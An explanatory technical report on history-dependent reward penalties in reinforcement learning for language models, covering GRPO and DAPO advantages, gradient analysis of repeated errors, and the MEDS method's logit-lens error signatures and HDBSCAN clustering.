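# History-dependent reward penalties in reinforcement learning

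## What is a history-dependent reward penalty?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A history-dependent reward penalty is a deduction from that score that grows with how often the model has failed in the same way earlier in its training. The deduction is small or zero for a first failure. Most recent work concerns language models learning to solve maths problems or carry out tasks with many steps.

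*The Past Is Not Past* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a competition problem as a case study: find the smallest positive integer that has three distinct divisors adding up to 2022. The answer is 1344, whose divisors 1344, 672 and 6 add up to 2022. The paper compares five wrong responses, and in three of them the model answered 1342. In several of the responses, the model misreads "has three divisors" as "has exactly three divisors", which is true only of squares of primes. It then reaches an equation with no whole-number solution and guesses.

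Suppose now that training returns to this problem on every pass through the data and samples 16 answers each time. (The numbers that follow are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.) A right answer earns 1. A wrong answer earns 0, minus 0.02 for each copy of it stored on earlier passes. On the first pass, five of the 16 answers are 1342, and the training program stores all five. Each 1342 on the second pass therefore earns −0.10. Four more appear on that pass, bringing the total to nine, so each 1342 on the third pass earns −0.18. A wrong answer that has never occurred before still earns 0.

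### The training loop around the penalty

Researchers call the model in training a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible output a probability. A *rollout* is one complete output or episode sampled from the policy. A *verifiable reward* comes from an automatic check, such as comparing the final answer with the known one. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, score a correct answer 1 and a wrong one 0, as in the example above. *Reward shaping* means adding to or subtracting from the task reward to steer learning. The deduction for repeated failure, or *recurrence penalty*, is one form of it.

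Many training methods also hold the policy near a starting point. In a *KL-regularised update* the program looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the rollout and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a reference policy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning began. The KL term grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

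The reward does not enter the update directly. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models to reason, the program samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and compares each with its peers:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_n)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_n)}.$$

$A_i$ is the *group-relative advantage* of rollout $i$. The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. DAPO (Yu et al., 2025), a variant of GRPO, lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster, discards groups whose answers are all correct or all incorrect, weights every token equally in the loss, deducts reward for overlong answers and drops the KL term.

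Under this formula, a penalty on some rollouts changes the advantages of all the others. Suppose that on the third pass four of the 16 answers are right, four repeat the wrong answer 1342, and eight are wrong in new ways. Without the penalty, every right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and every wrong one −0.58. With it, the repeated 1342s drop to −0.83 and the right answers drop slightly to 1.71. The new errors rise to −0.44, so training still discourages them, but less strongly.

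The penalty has a different effect when a group contains no right answer. Without a penalty, all 16 rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and GRPO learns nothing from the group. If four of the 16 answers are penalized, those four get an advantage of −1.73 and the other twelve get +0.58. Training then makes twelve wrong answers more likely only because they are new. A penalty of 0.01 gives the same advantages here as a penalty of 0.18, because the formula divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes more generally that this division gives extra weight to questions on which the rewards vary little.

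Repetition has a cost that plain accuracy hides, and the usual way to expose it is *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. A policy that always gives the same answer scores no better at pass@128 than at pass@1. Chen and colleagues set out the standard estimate in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). For each problem they sample $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

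$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers picked from the $n$ are all wrong. One correct answer in 16 gives a pass@8 of 0.50. The shortcut $1-(1-\tfrac{1}{16})^8$ gives 0.40, and Chen and colleagues show that it consistently underestimates pass@k. The estimate based on the fraction requires the $n$ answers to be independent draws from the model and $n$ to be reasonably large compared with $k$ (*Beyond Pass@k*, 2026).

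### The definition

A history-dependent reward penalty replaces the reward $r(x,y)$ at training step $t$ with

$$\tilde r_t(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, c_t(x,y).$$

Here $\lambda > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $c_t(x,y)$ measures how often failures of the same kind as $y$ have occurred. The program reads $c_t$ from an *error memory*, a record built from earlier rollouts. $c_t$ is zero for a correct rollout. In the opening example, $\lambda$ is 0.02 and $c_t$ is the number of 1342s from earlier passes.

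The subscript $t$ indicates that the penalty can change during training, unlike an ordinary penalty such as DAPO's deduction for long answers. In the experiments that *DAPO* reports, the deduction is zero for answers of up to 16,384 tokens and rises linearly to one point at 20,480 tokens. An answer of 18,432 tokens therefore loses half a point throughout training. Under a recurrence penalty, the same text can receive 0 on one pass and −0.18 two passes later. Two runs of the same program with different random seeds will usually store different failures, so they will score the same text differently.

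"History-dependent reward" also has an older meaning. *Reward Machines* (2020) and *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) deal with tasks in which the reward for an action depends on what the agent did earlier in the same episode (one complete attempt at the task). For example, opening a door might earn a reward only if the agent has already picked up the key. This rule doesn't change during training, so an agent that replays the whole episode gets the same total reward at any point in training. A recurrence penalty instead depends on the history of training.

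### How far back the memory reaches

Some methods look only at the current batch of rollouts. Song and colleagues test a penalty that lowers the training signal for each answer by the fraction of its group that repeats it. If four of 16 rollouts answer 1342, each loses 3/16, or about 0.19. Hu and colleagues, in *Rewarding the Rare* (2026), sort the rollouts for a problem by solution strategy and divide each advantage by $f^{\alpha}$, where $f$ is the number of rollouts that used the strategy and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, so that an unusual correct solution counts for more than a common one. Neither method carries anything over to the next pass, so four 1342s are treated the same on the tenth pass as on the first. Song and colleagues point out that the policy could avoid the repetition penalty without exploring, by producing the same set of distinct wrong answers on every pass.

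Other methods base the penalty only on the current episode. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025), the model gets several tries at one problem, and the episode loses more reward the fewer distinct answers it contains. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) penalizes actions that bring no new observation, to address the case of an agent in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, that repeats an invalid action until it runs out of steps. The record of past behavior in these methods resets with each episode. Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games with a similar episodic memory, note in *Never Give Up* (2020) that a state the agent has visited thousands of times in earlier episodes still counts as new if the agent has not yet visited it in the current one.

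This report covers reward penalties that use a memory spanning the whole training run. Liu and colleagues' method, MEDS, keeps such a memory for every prompt. Song and colleagues count how often each final answer has come up since training began. *PEARL* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a memory that spans many updates but drops its oldest entries.

Whether it helps to remember past episodes depends on the task. The clearest measurements come from *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023), which tested a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states rather than a penalty for returning to familiar ones. Agents learned to cross a series of rooms with lava walls, with a bonus based either on all past episodes or on the current episode alone. When every episode used the same map, the agent with the long memory earned an average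 reward of 0.99 and the agent with the short memory 0.83. When each episode drew one of ten maps, the figures were 0.02 and 0.78. With the long memory, a location counted as familiar even if the agent had only visited it on a different map, which discouraged the agent from places it still needed to explore. In a maze of corridors that never changed, the agent with the long memory earned 0.96 and the other 0.10, because an agent that forgets its dead ends can go down the same one in every episode.

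These experiments used small grid worlds with five runs per setting and tested only bonuses, but the same logic applies to penalties. A maths problem repeated word for word on every pass looks much more like the single map than the ten maps.

### What every scheme has to settle

A designer must decide what counts as the same failure, how the memory changes as training goes on, and how the penalty grows.

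Sameness is the hardest of these to get right. The simplest rule compares final answers, and Song and colleagues treat two answers as the same if they are mathematically equivalent. Liu and colleagues instead group wrong responses by numbers read from the network's layers, hoping to catch a shared line of reasoning. For the problem about 2022, their method grouped one response that answered 1342 with one that answered 1351, and put two other 1342 responses in a different group. The two rules would therefore penalize the same rollouts differently. The room-crossing experiments give an idea of how much this choice can matter. When no map repeated and the program counted visits by position, it scored 0.00 with the long memory. When Henaff and colleagues had it count the text messages that the game displays, it scored 0.99 with the same kind of memory.

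The method needs rules for when to start penalizing and when to delete entries from the memory. Liu and colleagues use the first pass mainly to fill the memory and apply no penalty during it. Yang and colleagues delete entries after 25 updates. One reason to delete old entries is that they describe a policy that training has since changed, but if entries are deleted quickly, an error that returns after a long gap will be treated as new.

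A penalty that grows linearly by 0.02 per repeat reaches 1 after fifty repeats, which is the whole difference between a right and a wrong answer, and it keeps growing. A logarithmic penalty of $0.1\ln(c+1)$, where $c$ is the number of repeats, is 0.24 after ten repeats and 0.39 after fifty. Liu and colleagues use a logarithm and add a *cap*, the largest penalty allowed for any number of repeats. Yang and colleagues leave the reward unchanged and act one step later, multiplying the negative advantage of a recurring bad decision. Their method doesn't strictly fit the definition above, but it uses memory for the same purpose.

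### Notes that an agent reads

Another common way to give a model a record of its failures is to include a written account of them in its input. Reflexion, a well-known example, has the model reflect on its mistakes while it works. Amin and Yildirim (2026), in *Self-Review Reinforcement Learning (SRRL) with Cross-Episode Memory and Policy Distillation*, use the idea in training and store successful self-reviews for reuse on similar tasks. Such notes change what the model reads but don't increase the penalty for repeating an error. With a recurrence penalty, the policy never sees the record, which affects it only through the reward or the advantage, and the developers can delete the record once training ends.

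The difference matters in practice because having a failure in its context can make a model more likely to repeat it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six small language models on tool calls and program repair. When the transcript included the failed action and its error message, the odds of producing each token of that action again rose by a factor of about 2.8. The presence of the failed call's wording accounted for 83 per cent of the harm, whatever the message said about the call's success. The largest model had 1.7 billion parameters, so these figures may not hold for the far larger models in use today. A recurrence penalty avoids this problem because it does not add the failed call to the model's context.

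## Why does a policy in training keep repeating the same failures?

Ordinary training already lowers the probability of a frequent error more strongly than that of a rare one, provided the policy sometimes solves the problem. On problems the policy never solves, training no longer pushes down errors at all. A simplified policy shows why.

### The ordinary gradient

Suppose that for one prompt the policy is just a table with a score $\theta_y$ for every possible output $y$. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

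$$\pi(y) = \frac{e^{\theta_y}}{\sum_z e^{\theta_z}}.$$

The expected reward is $J = \sum_z \pi(z)\,r(z)$. Raising the score of $y$ makes $y$ more likely and everything else proportionally less likely, so $\partial \pi(z)/\partial\theta_y$ is $\pi(y)(1-\pi(y))$ for $z=y$ and $-\pi(z)\pi(y)$ for any other $z$. Putting this into the derivative of $J$ gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y)\,r(y) - \pi(y)\sum_z \pi(z)\,r(z) = \pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - J\bigr).$$

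*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves the general form, for tasks with many steps.

Each update changes an answer's score by this gradient times the learning rate. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, then $J$ is the chance of a right answer, and the gradient for a wrong answer $y$ is $-\pi(y)J$. Suppose the policy solves the problem about 2022 on 20 per cent of tries, answers 1342 on 30 per cent and answers 1351 on 2 per cent. The gradient is −0.06 for 1342 and −0.004 for 1351, so an update lowers the score of the more common error fifteen times as much.

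If the policy never finds the correct answer, 1344, then $J$ and every gradient are zero. Even if half of all rollouts gave the wrong answer 1342, that answer's score would not change.

Learning slows well before $J$ reaches zero. With two possible answers and probability $\varepsilon$ on the right one, the gap between their scores closes at a rate of $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, which is 0.18 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and 0.002 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.001. In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) call this self-trapping, where a policy that puts nearly all its probability on one inferior answer can take exponentially long to leave it. With more than two answers, the best answer's probability can even fall at first.

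Sampling adds to the problem, because the training program can use only the rollouts it draws. If the policy solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, 85 per cent of groups of 16 rollouts will be all wrong and give GRPO no signal. Such groups are common. In *Don't Waste Mistakes*, Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems with 16 rollouts per prompt. Nearly 45 per cent of the groups were all wrong early in training, and about 35 per cent still were at the end.

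This also happens outside GRPO. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that the expected gradient for a prompt is close to zero whenever its rewards vary little, regardless of their average, and that the same holds for PPO, the older algorithm GRPO is based on. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examines 190 problems that a small model got either right in all 512 rollouts or wrong in all 512. On these problems, the reward signal vanished and the KL term dominated, so the update mostly kept the policy close to its reference.

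### What a recurrence penalty adds

Now replace $r(y)$ with $r(y) - \lambda c(y)$, and treat the counts as fixed during the update. The same derivation gives

$$\pi(y)\bigl(r(y)-J\bigr) \;-\; \lambda\,\pi(y)\bigl(c(y)-\mathbb{E}[c]\bigr),$$

where $\mathbb{E}[c]=\sum_z\pi(z)c(z)$ is the average count over the policy's outputs. The second term does not need any right answers. It lowers the score of errors that have recurred more than average and raises the score of the rest.

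Suppose that on an unsolved problem the policy answers 1342 half the time and gives five other wrong answers 10 per cent of the time each. The memory holds ten more copies of 1342 than of any other answer, and $\lambda$ is 0.02. The gradient is −0.05 for 1342 and +0.01 for each of the others. After one step with a learning rate of 1, the probability of 1342 falls by about 3 per cent in relative terms, and that of each other wrong answer rises by about 3 per cent. The probability of a right answer that started out very unlikely rises by about 2 per cent, almost entirely because 1342 has become less likely. The penalty therefore makes the policy repeat a known error less often, but doesn't guide it to the right answer.

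The extra term is also zero when the policy gives only one answer, because that answer's count equals the average count. In GRPO, 16 copies of the answer 1342 all receive the same penalty, so each gets an advantage of zero. A recurrence penalty therefore has to act while the policy still produces some alternatives.

### Repetition spreads from solved problems

In the table model, each prompt has its own scores, so a problem without a right answer would stay as it was. That would explain why errors persist but not why they become more concentrated. In a real network, all prompts share the same parameters, so training on one problem changes the answers to others.

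Song and colleagues measured this by comparing the answers drawn during a training run with an equal number from the untrained base model. For example, a run that draws 16 answers per question on each pass has drawn 160 per question after ten passes, so they compared it with 160 per question from the base model. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base on 7,500 competition problems from MATH and 3,840 harder questions from the dataset used to train DAPO. The training runs solved new questions faster at first, but then slowed down and ended up solving fewer questions than sampling from the base model did.

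Luck aside, this could not happen if training on one question did not affect the others. An unsolved question gives no reward gradient, so the policy would keep sampling its answers from the base model's distribution, and the KL term would help keep it there. Song and colleagues conclude that the loss of diversity on solved questions transfers to unsolved ones. They also found that the training run produced fewer distinct answers than the base model on unsolved questions. That count alone does not establish the transfer, because the questions left unsolved by training may differ from those left unsolved by plain sampling.

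 The number of solved questions does not have this weakness.

Answers to unsolved questions collapse only partially. After GRPO training, eight answers to an unsolved question still included 4.8 distinct ones on average, compared with 2.3 for a solved question. When answers repeat, the reasoning seems to repeat too. *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that rollouts with the same wrong answer share more wording than rollouts with different wrong answers.

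### Why more randomness may not help

A common remedy for lost diversity is an *entropy bonus*, extra reward for randomness in the current policy. Training programs usually compute the entropy $H = -\sum_v \pi(v)\log\pi(v)$ over the possible next tokens $v$ and average it over the response. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, derive its gradient on a token's score:

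$$-\pi(v)\bigl(\log\pi(v) + H\bigr).$$

An entropy bonus lowers the scores of unusually likely tokens and raises those of unlikely ones. Its gradient doesn't vanish at $J=0$, so it still changes the policy on unsolved problems. But the formula doesn't include the reward or the past, and the easiest way for the policy to become more random is often to vary its wording.

A model that always misreads "three divisors" as "exactly three divisors", but phrases the misreading in eight equally likely ways, has an entropy of $\ln 8$, or 2.08. A second model that reads the problem correctly half the time, with one phrasing for each reading, has an entropy of $\ln 2$, or 0.69. An entropy bonus would therefore reward the first model three times as much, even though it never solves the problem. Liu and colleagues make this argument for their memory-based method, but they illustrate it with a diagram and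 do not test it directly.

Accuracy results fit the argument. In *DyJR* (2026), adding a standard entropy bonus to GRPO changed average accuracy from 29.8 to 29.7 per cent. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that a bonus kept token entropy higher than GRPO did, but average pass@32 fell from 70.1 to 69.5 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 77.2 to 76.9 on a 7-billion-parameter one. They reason that wrong solutions vastly outnumber right ones, so most of the added randomness produces errors. A variant that steers entropy towards a moving target scored slightly higher than GRPO, at 70.7 and 78.1. None of these figures measures whether a particular error stopped recurring.

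*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes token entropy from variety in correct solution strategies. Across six training objectives and two model sizes, failed rollouts kept higher token entropy than successful ones, while the estimated range of correct strategies shrank. Too much randomness is also harmful. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a model that, after training, was uncertain about nearly every token and wrote largely meaningless text.

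### Penalizing wrong answers without a memory

Zhu, Xia and colleagues tested a blunter approach: they trained only on the wrong answers. Each wrong response earned −1, and the program ignored the right ones. A second run did the reverse. Both used the 7,500 MATH problems with eight rollouts per prompt. The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in per cent, were:

| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 |
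|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, right answers weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on wrong answers alone nearly matched GRPO at pass@1 and kept the base model's pass@256 on MATH. Training on right answers alone lost 5.7 points there. (AIME 2025, a competition set, has only 30 problems, so 53.3 against 50.0 is a difference of one problem.)

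The token-level gradient suggests why. When a sampled token belongs to a wrong response, the update lowers its score in proportion to $\pi(1-\pi)$ and raises every other token's score in proportion to that token's current probability. Tokens with probability near 1, such as those required by ordinary grammar, barely change, and the freed probability goes to alternatives that were already plausible. Rewarding a right answer, by contrast, takes probability from all the alternatives, including other correct solutions. However, performance declined after hundreds of steps of training on wrong answers alone, which did not happen when right answers kept a small weight, and the experiments used only Qwen models.

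If the recurrence penalty is the same for every wrong answer, then on a problem the policy never solves, $c(y)$ equals $\mathbb{E}[c]$ for every answer and the pushes cancel on average. A single batch still lowers the probability of the answers it contains, but those answers are sampled at random. The penalty must therefore differ between wrong answers to create a consistent push.

A follow-up on harder problems supports this. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems that it initially solved less than 20 per cent of the time. The weighted method from the table, here with a weight of 0.5 on right answers, did not beat GRPO on any of four test sets. On AIME 2024, its pass@256 was 56.7, compared with 70.0 for GRPO and 73.3 for the untrained model.

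Their own method, NAPO, uses GRPO for groups with a right answer and gives graded penalties in all-wrong groups. The largest penalties go to responses whose uncertainty is concentrated in the first fifth of the text, because such wrong answers were more common on problems that the policy was about to solve for the first time. NAPO reached a pass@256 of 80.0 on AIME 2024. When the team instead gave every response in an all-wrong group the same advantage of −0.1, pass@8 on AIME 2024 was 27 points below NAPO's and far below plain GRPO's. The comparison uses repeated evaluations of fixed models, not repeated training runs. On a Llama model, NAPO did worse than GRPO on AIME 2025.

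Feng and colleagues penalize wrong answers more heavily the more confident the policy is in them. Over two runs, this raised pass@16 on MATH from 72.7 to 75.3 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 82.7 to 84.4 for Qwen-2.5-3B. Confidence can partly replace a count of how often each error occurs, since a policy produces its most likely errors most often. But confidence is measured on the exact wording, so it may be understated for a mistake that the policy can phrase in many ways. Penalizing errors with early uncertainty is a quite different rule, yet each rule beat GRPO in its own experiments, so it is hard to tell which wrong answers deserve the larger penalty. A method with a memory therefore has to beat more than plain GRPO to show that the memory causes the improvement.

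### Losing answers once found

Policies also stop solving problems they used to solve. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) call the combined gain and loss of solved problems *correct-set turnover*. They count a problem as mastered when every rollout in its group is correct, and define retention as the share of mastered problems that are still mastered some steps later.

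A policy can start failing again on a problem it has mastered. When every answer is right, $J$ is 1 and $r(y)-J$ is zero, so the problem no longer contributes a reward gradient. Updates from other problems can then shift the policy's answers to this one, and no reward gradient counteracts the shift until a wrong answer appears in a group.

When Qin and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that handles images and text, with GRPO, validation accuracy levelled off after about 100 steps. The number of validation problems that the model had once solved but now got wrong kept rising, so new successes increasingly replaced lost ones. In a separate run that brought mastered training problems back for review, 269 of 1,275 reviews (21 per cent) produced a mixture of right and wrong answers. The reviews were meant to prevent forgetting, so this figure is not an estimate for plain GRPO. When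 reviews were delayed by 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps, retention fell further below that of immediate review as the delay grew.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues saw similar turnover using a lenient standard, which counts a problem as solved if any of 64 rollouts is correct. In one set of runs on 1,024 training problems, 120 problems became solved and 116 became unsolved. Chance explains some of this turnover. A problem with a steady 1 per cent success rate has only a 47 per cent chance of yielding at least one right answer in 64 tries, so it can switch between solved and unsolved even if the policy doesn't change. Both sets of counts record only whether answers were right, so they cannot show how often the policy makes an old error on a newly unsolved problem rather than a new one.

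## How does a training run remember its errors and charge for repeats?

MEDS, the method of Liu and colleagues, adds one stage to DAPO. After a checker has marked the answers and before the program computes advantages, the program compares each wrong answer with others the policy has given to the same problem, and lowers its reward if it belongs to a familiar kind. Each training step covers 512 problems with 16 rollouts each, or 8,192 rollouts in all. For a single problem, the cycle goes like this:

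1. The policy writes 16 answers and the checker marks each one right or wrong.
2. The program finds the first token of each final answer and records the score that each of the last 14 layers of the network gives to that token.
3. It scales these 14 numbers so that, as a vector, they have length 1.
4. It adds the vector to the memory for this problem.
5. It sorts the memory into clusters with an algorithm called HDBSCAN.
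6. If a wrong answer falls in a cluster $C$ with $|C|$ members, the program subtracts $\min(\alpha \ln(|C|+1),\, \beta)$ from its reward.

DAPO then turns the rewards into advantages and updates the policy as usual. The first pass mainly fills the memory, so the penalties start only when a problem appears for the second time.

### A signature for an error

A language model of this kind passes text through a stack of layers. At each token position, every layer produces a vector called a hidden state. The model multiplies the last layer's hidden state by an output matrix $W_U$ to get one score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary.

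Nothing stops a program from applying the same matrix to the hidden state of an earlier layer. Researchers call this the *logit lens*. *PatchLens* (2026) describes it as asking what the model would choose if it had to commit to a prediction at that layer. MEDS needs the score of only one token, the first token $y^*$ of the final answer. Yang and colleagues, who use almost the same signature for agents, write the score at layer $\ell$ as

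$$z^{(\ell)} = \langle h^{(\ell)}, W_{y^*} \rangle,$$

where $h^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state from which the model predicts the token and $W_{y^*}$ is that token's row of the output matrix.

When the policy starts its final answer, it has already written out its reasoning, so the hidden state can draw on all of it. Liu and colleagues argue that two responses with similar reasoning activate similar features in each layer, so the answer token's score should rise and fall in a similar way. They drop the earlier layers because those mostly handle simpler properties of the text. The last 14 layers are exactly half of the 28 in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, so the same setting falls four layers short of the "latter half" that the general formula calls for.

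The signature adds little computation or storage, because the model computes the hidden states anyway and the program stores only 14 numbers per answer. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MEDS took about 6 per cent longer than DAPO over 50 steps and 9 per cent longer over 100.

The meaning of the 14 numbers is less clear. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the output matrix is suited to the last layer's hidden states, and that earlier layers may organize their information very differently. It also describes the logit lens as correlational, so a score at some layer does not reveal what caused the answer. In one response that Liu and colleagues print in full, the answer token's score is −60 at layer 25 and +34 at layer 28. A single logit means little without the scores of the competing tokens, so the −60 does not show that the token ranked low at layer 25.

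Clustering can work without readable scores, as long as similar errors produce similar scores and different errors produce different ones. Neither is guaranteed. For example, two quite different computations can produce the same 14 numbers. When Liu and colleagues had another model sort pairs of wrong answers, it agreed with the clusters on 61.2 per cent of pairs.

### How HDBSCAN finds clusters

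Nobody knows in advance how many kinds of mistake a policy will make on a given problem, so an algorithm that needs a preset number of clusters would be a poor fit. HDBSCAN, which Campello, Moulavi and Sander developed, works out the number from the data. It forms clusters where many points lie close together and leaves isolated points out of every cluster. The hdbscan library is a widely used Python version.

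The algorithm starts by pushing isolated points further away. The *core distance* of a point, $\text{core}_k(a)$, is the distance to its $k$th nearest neighbour. HDBSCAN replaces the ordinary distance $d(a,b)$ between two points with

$$\max\{\text{core}_k(a),\ \text{core}_k(b),\ d(a,b)\}.$$

The adjustment moves a point with no close neighbours away from all other points and leaves points in crowded regions where they are. Without it, one stray point halfway between two clusters could join them into one.

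Next, HDBSCAN links the points into a tree, shortest links first, until all of them are connected. Then it cuts the links, longest first. If a cut leaves two parts that both reach the minimum cluster size, HDBSCAN counts it as a real split. If one part is too small, its points drop out and the rest remain the same cluster.

This produces clusters inside clusters, and HDBSCAN has to choose among them. It prefers those that survive the cutting for longest. With $\lambda = 1/\text{distance}$, the stability of a cluster is

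$$\sum_{p} (\lambda_p - \lambda_{\text{birth}}),$$

where $\lambda_{\text{birth}}$ marks the cut at which the cluster appeared and $\lambda_p$ the cut at which point $p$ left it. HDBSCAN keeps a parent cluster if it is more stable than its children put together, and otherwise keeps the children. Any point outside the chosen clusters gets the label −1, for noise.

Liu and colleagues set the minimum cluster size to 2 and $k$, which the software calls the minimum number of samples, to 1. These settings are about as permissive as possible. With $k=1$, the first stage has no effect, because a point's nearest neighbour is never further away than any other point, so $d(a,b)$ is always at least as large as both core distances. MEDS therefore loses the protection against bridges, but few points end up as noise. In the hdbscan parameter guide's example, which clusters images of handwritten digits with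 a minimum cluster size of 60, most points were noise with $k=60$, while most belonged to a cluster with $k=1$.

A minimum cluster size of 2 lets any pair of neighbouring errors form a cluster, which can break up groups that belong together. In scikit-learn's *Demo of HDBSCAN clustering algorithm*, which uses 750 artificial points drawn from four groups, HDBSCAN found four clusters with a minimum size of 5 and 91 with a minimum size of 3. If MEDS similarly split one common error across many small clusters, the penalty for that error would be too small. Yang and colleagues require at least ten members and set $k$ to 5. They can use these values because their memory pools decisions from many tasks, whereas MEDS keeps a separate memory for each problem and adds at most 16 entries to it per pass.

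According to hdbscan's *API Reference*, the algorithm does not return just one cluster by default. With a minimum cluster size of 2, it therefore needs at least two clusters of two, so a problem with three stored errors has no clusters. If the policy makes the same mistake every time, which is the situation the penalty is for, HDBSCAN must either split the copies into two or more clusters or label them all as noise. Liu and colleagues do not mention changing this default.

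### How large the penalty gets

The experiments used $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.2$ for Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and values five times smaller for Qwen3-8B. The formula then gives:

| Members of the cluster | Penalty ($\alpha=0.1$, $\beta=0.2$) | Without the cap | Penalty ($\alpha=0.02$, $\beta=0.04$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.022 |
| 3 | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.028 |
| 5 | 0.179 | 0.179 | 0.036 |
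| 7 | 0.200 | 0.208 | 0.040 |
| 20 | 0.200 | 0.304 | 0.040 |

The penalty reaches the cap when $|C|+1$ exceeds $e^{\beta/\alpha}$. The ratio $\beta/\alpha$ is 2 in both settings and $e^2$ is about 7.4, so both hit the cap at seven members. (This takes the logarithm in the paper to be the natural one, as it is in the usual programming libraries. With base 10 the cap would not apply until the 99th member.)

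Seven copies is a low threshold for the cap, because a single pass supplies up to 16 wrong answers. A common error can reach the cap before the program has applied any penalty, and just two copies bring 55 per cent of the maximum. MEDS also has no rule for deleting old entries, so an error that has reached the cap stays there unless the clusters change. The penalty for frequent errors therefore soon becomes almost all-or-nothing. It separates familiar errors from unfamiliar ones, but an error with seven copies in memory gets the same penalty as one with seventy.

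The count also seems to include the current pass. Liu and colleagues define the memory as running up to the current epoch, and the penalty depends on the cluster that contains the new answer. If seven of the 16 rollouts on the second pass make a mistake that never occurred on the first, and those seven form a cluster, each loses 0.2 immediately. In the invented example about 1342 that opened the discussion, by contrast, a new error was not penalized the first time, however many rollouts made it. MEDS therefore partly penalizes repetition within a batch, which a method with no long-term memory could also do.

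The smaller setting has roughly a fifth of the effect when a group contains some correct answers, because the gap between right and wrong then dominates the standard deviation. In an all-wrong group, the two settings are equivalent because only the relative sizes of the penalties matter. Suppose eight answers in an all-wrong group belong to a cluster of 20, four belong to clusters of two, and four are noise and go unpenalized. Under either setting, the advantages are −0.88 for the first eight, +0.21 for the next four and +1.55 for the noise. The update makes the four answers in small clusters more likely, even though they were penalized for repeating an error, because their penalty is smaller than the group's average.

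### Two different 1342s

The table illustrates the method with the problem about divisors adding up to 2022. It lists the five wrong responses under Liu and colleagues' cluster labels. The last column shows what the penalty would be if the memory held only these five responses and $\alpha$ were 0.1.

| Response | Answer | Approach | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1342 | Assumes the number is the square of a prime and tries primes one after another | 0.110 |
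| A2 | 1351 | Makes the same assumption and tries to solve the resulting equation | 0.110 |
| B1 | 1342 | Starts from the square of a prime, then searches for a number whose divisors *all* add up to 2022 | 0.139 |
| B2 | 1342 | Searches for a number with any three divisors, other than 1, that add up to 2022 | 0.139 |
| B3 | 1349 | Assumes the three divisors are 1, $d$ and $n/d$ | 0.139 |

A program that compared final answers would instead put the three 1342s together and treat 1351 and 1349 as one-off errors.

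The paper gives each response's scores from all 28 layers, so we can retrace the grouping. If we scale the vector of each response's last 14 scores to length 1, A1 is 0.057 from A2 and 0.14 and 0.16 from the other two 1342s. The three responses in cluster B are 0.045 to 0.074 from one another, and each is at least 0.12 from either A. When HDBSCAN links these five points, the longest link, 0.12, joins the As to the Bs. Cutting it leaves groups of two and three, both large enough to count as clusters, and these match the clusters in the paper.

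The final answers can have little influence on this result because Qwen models write numbers one digit at a time. The first token is "1" in all five responses, as it would be for the correct answer, so the differences between the signatures must come from the text before the answer. But if the same faulty reasoning led to 1342 in one response and 2021 in another, the program would compare the scores of two different tokens, "1" and "2", and might classify one kind of error as two.

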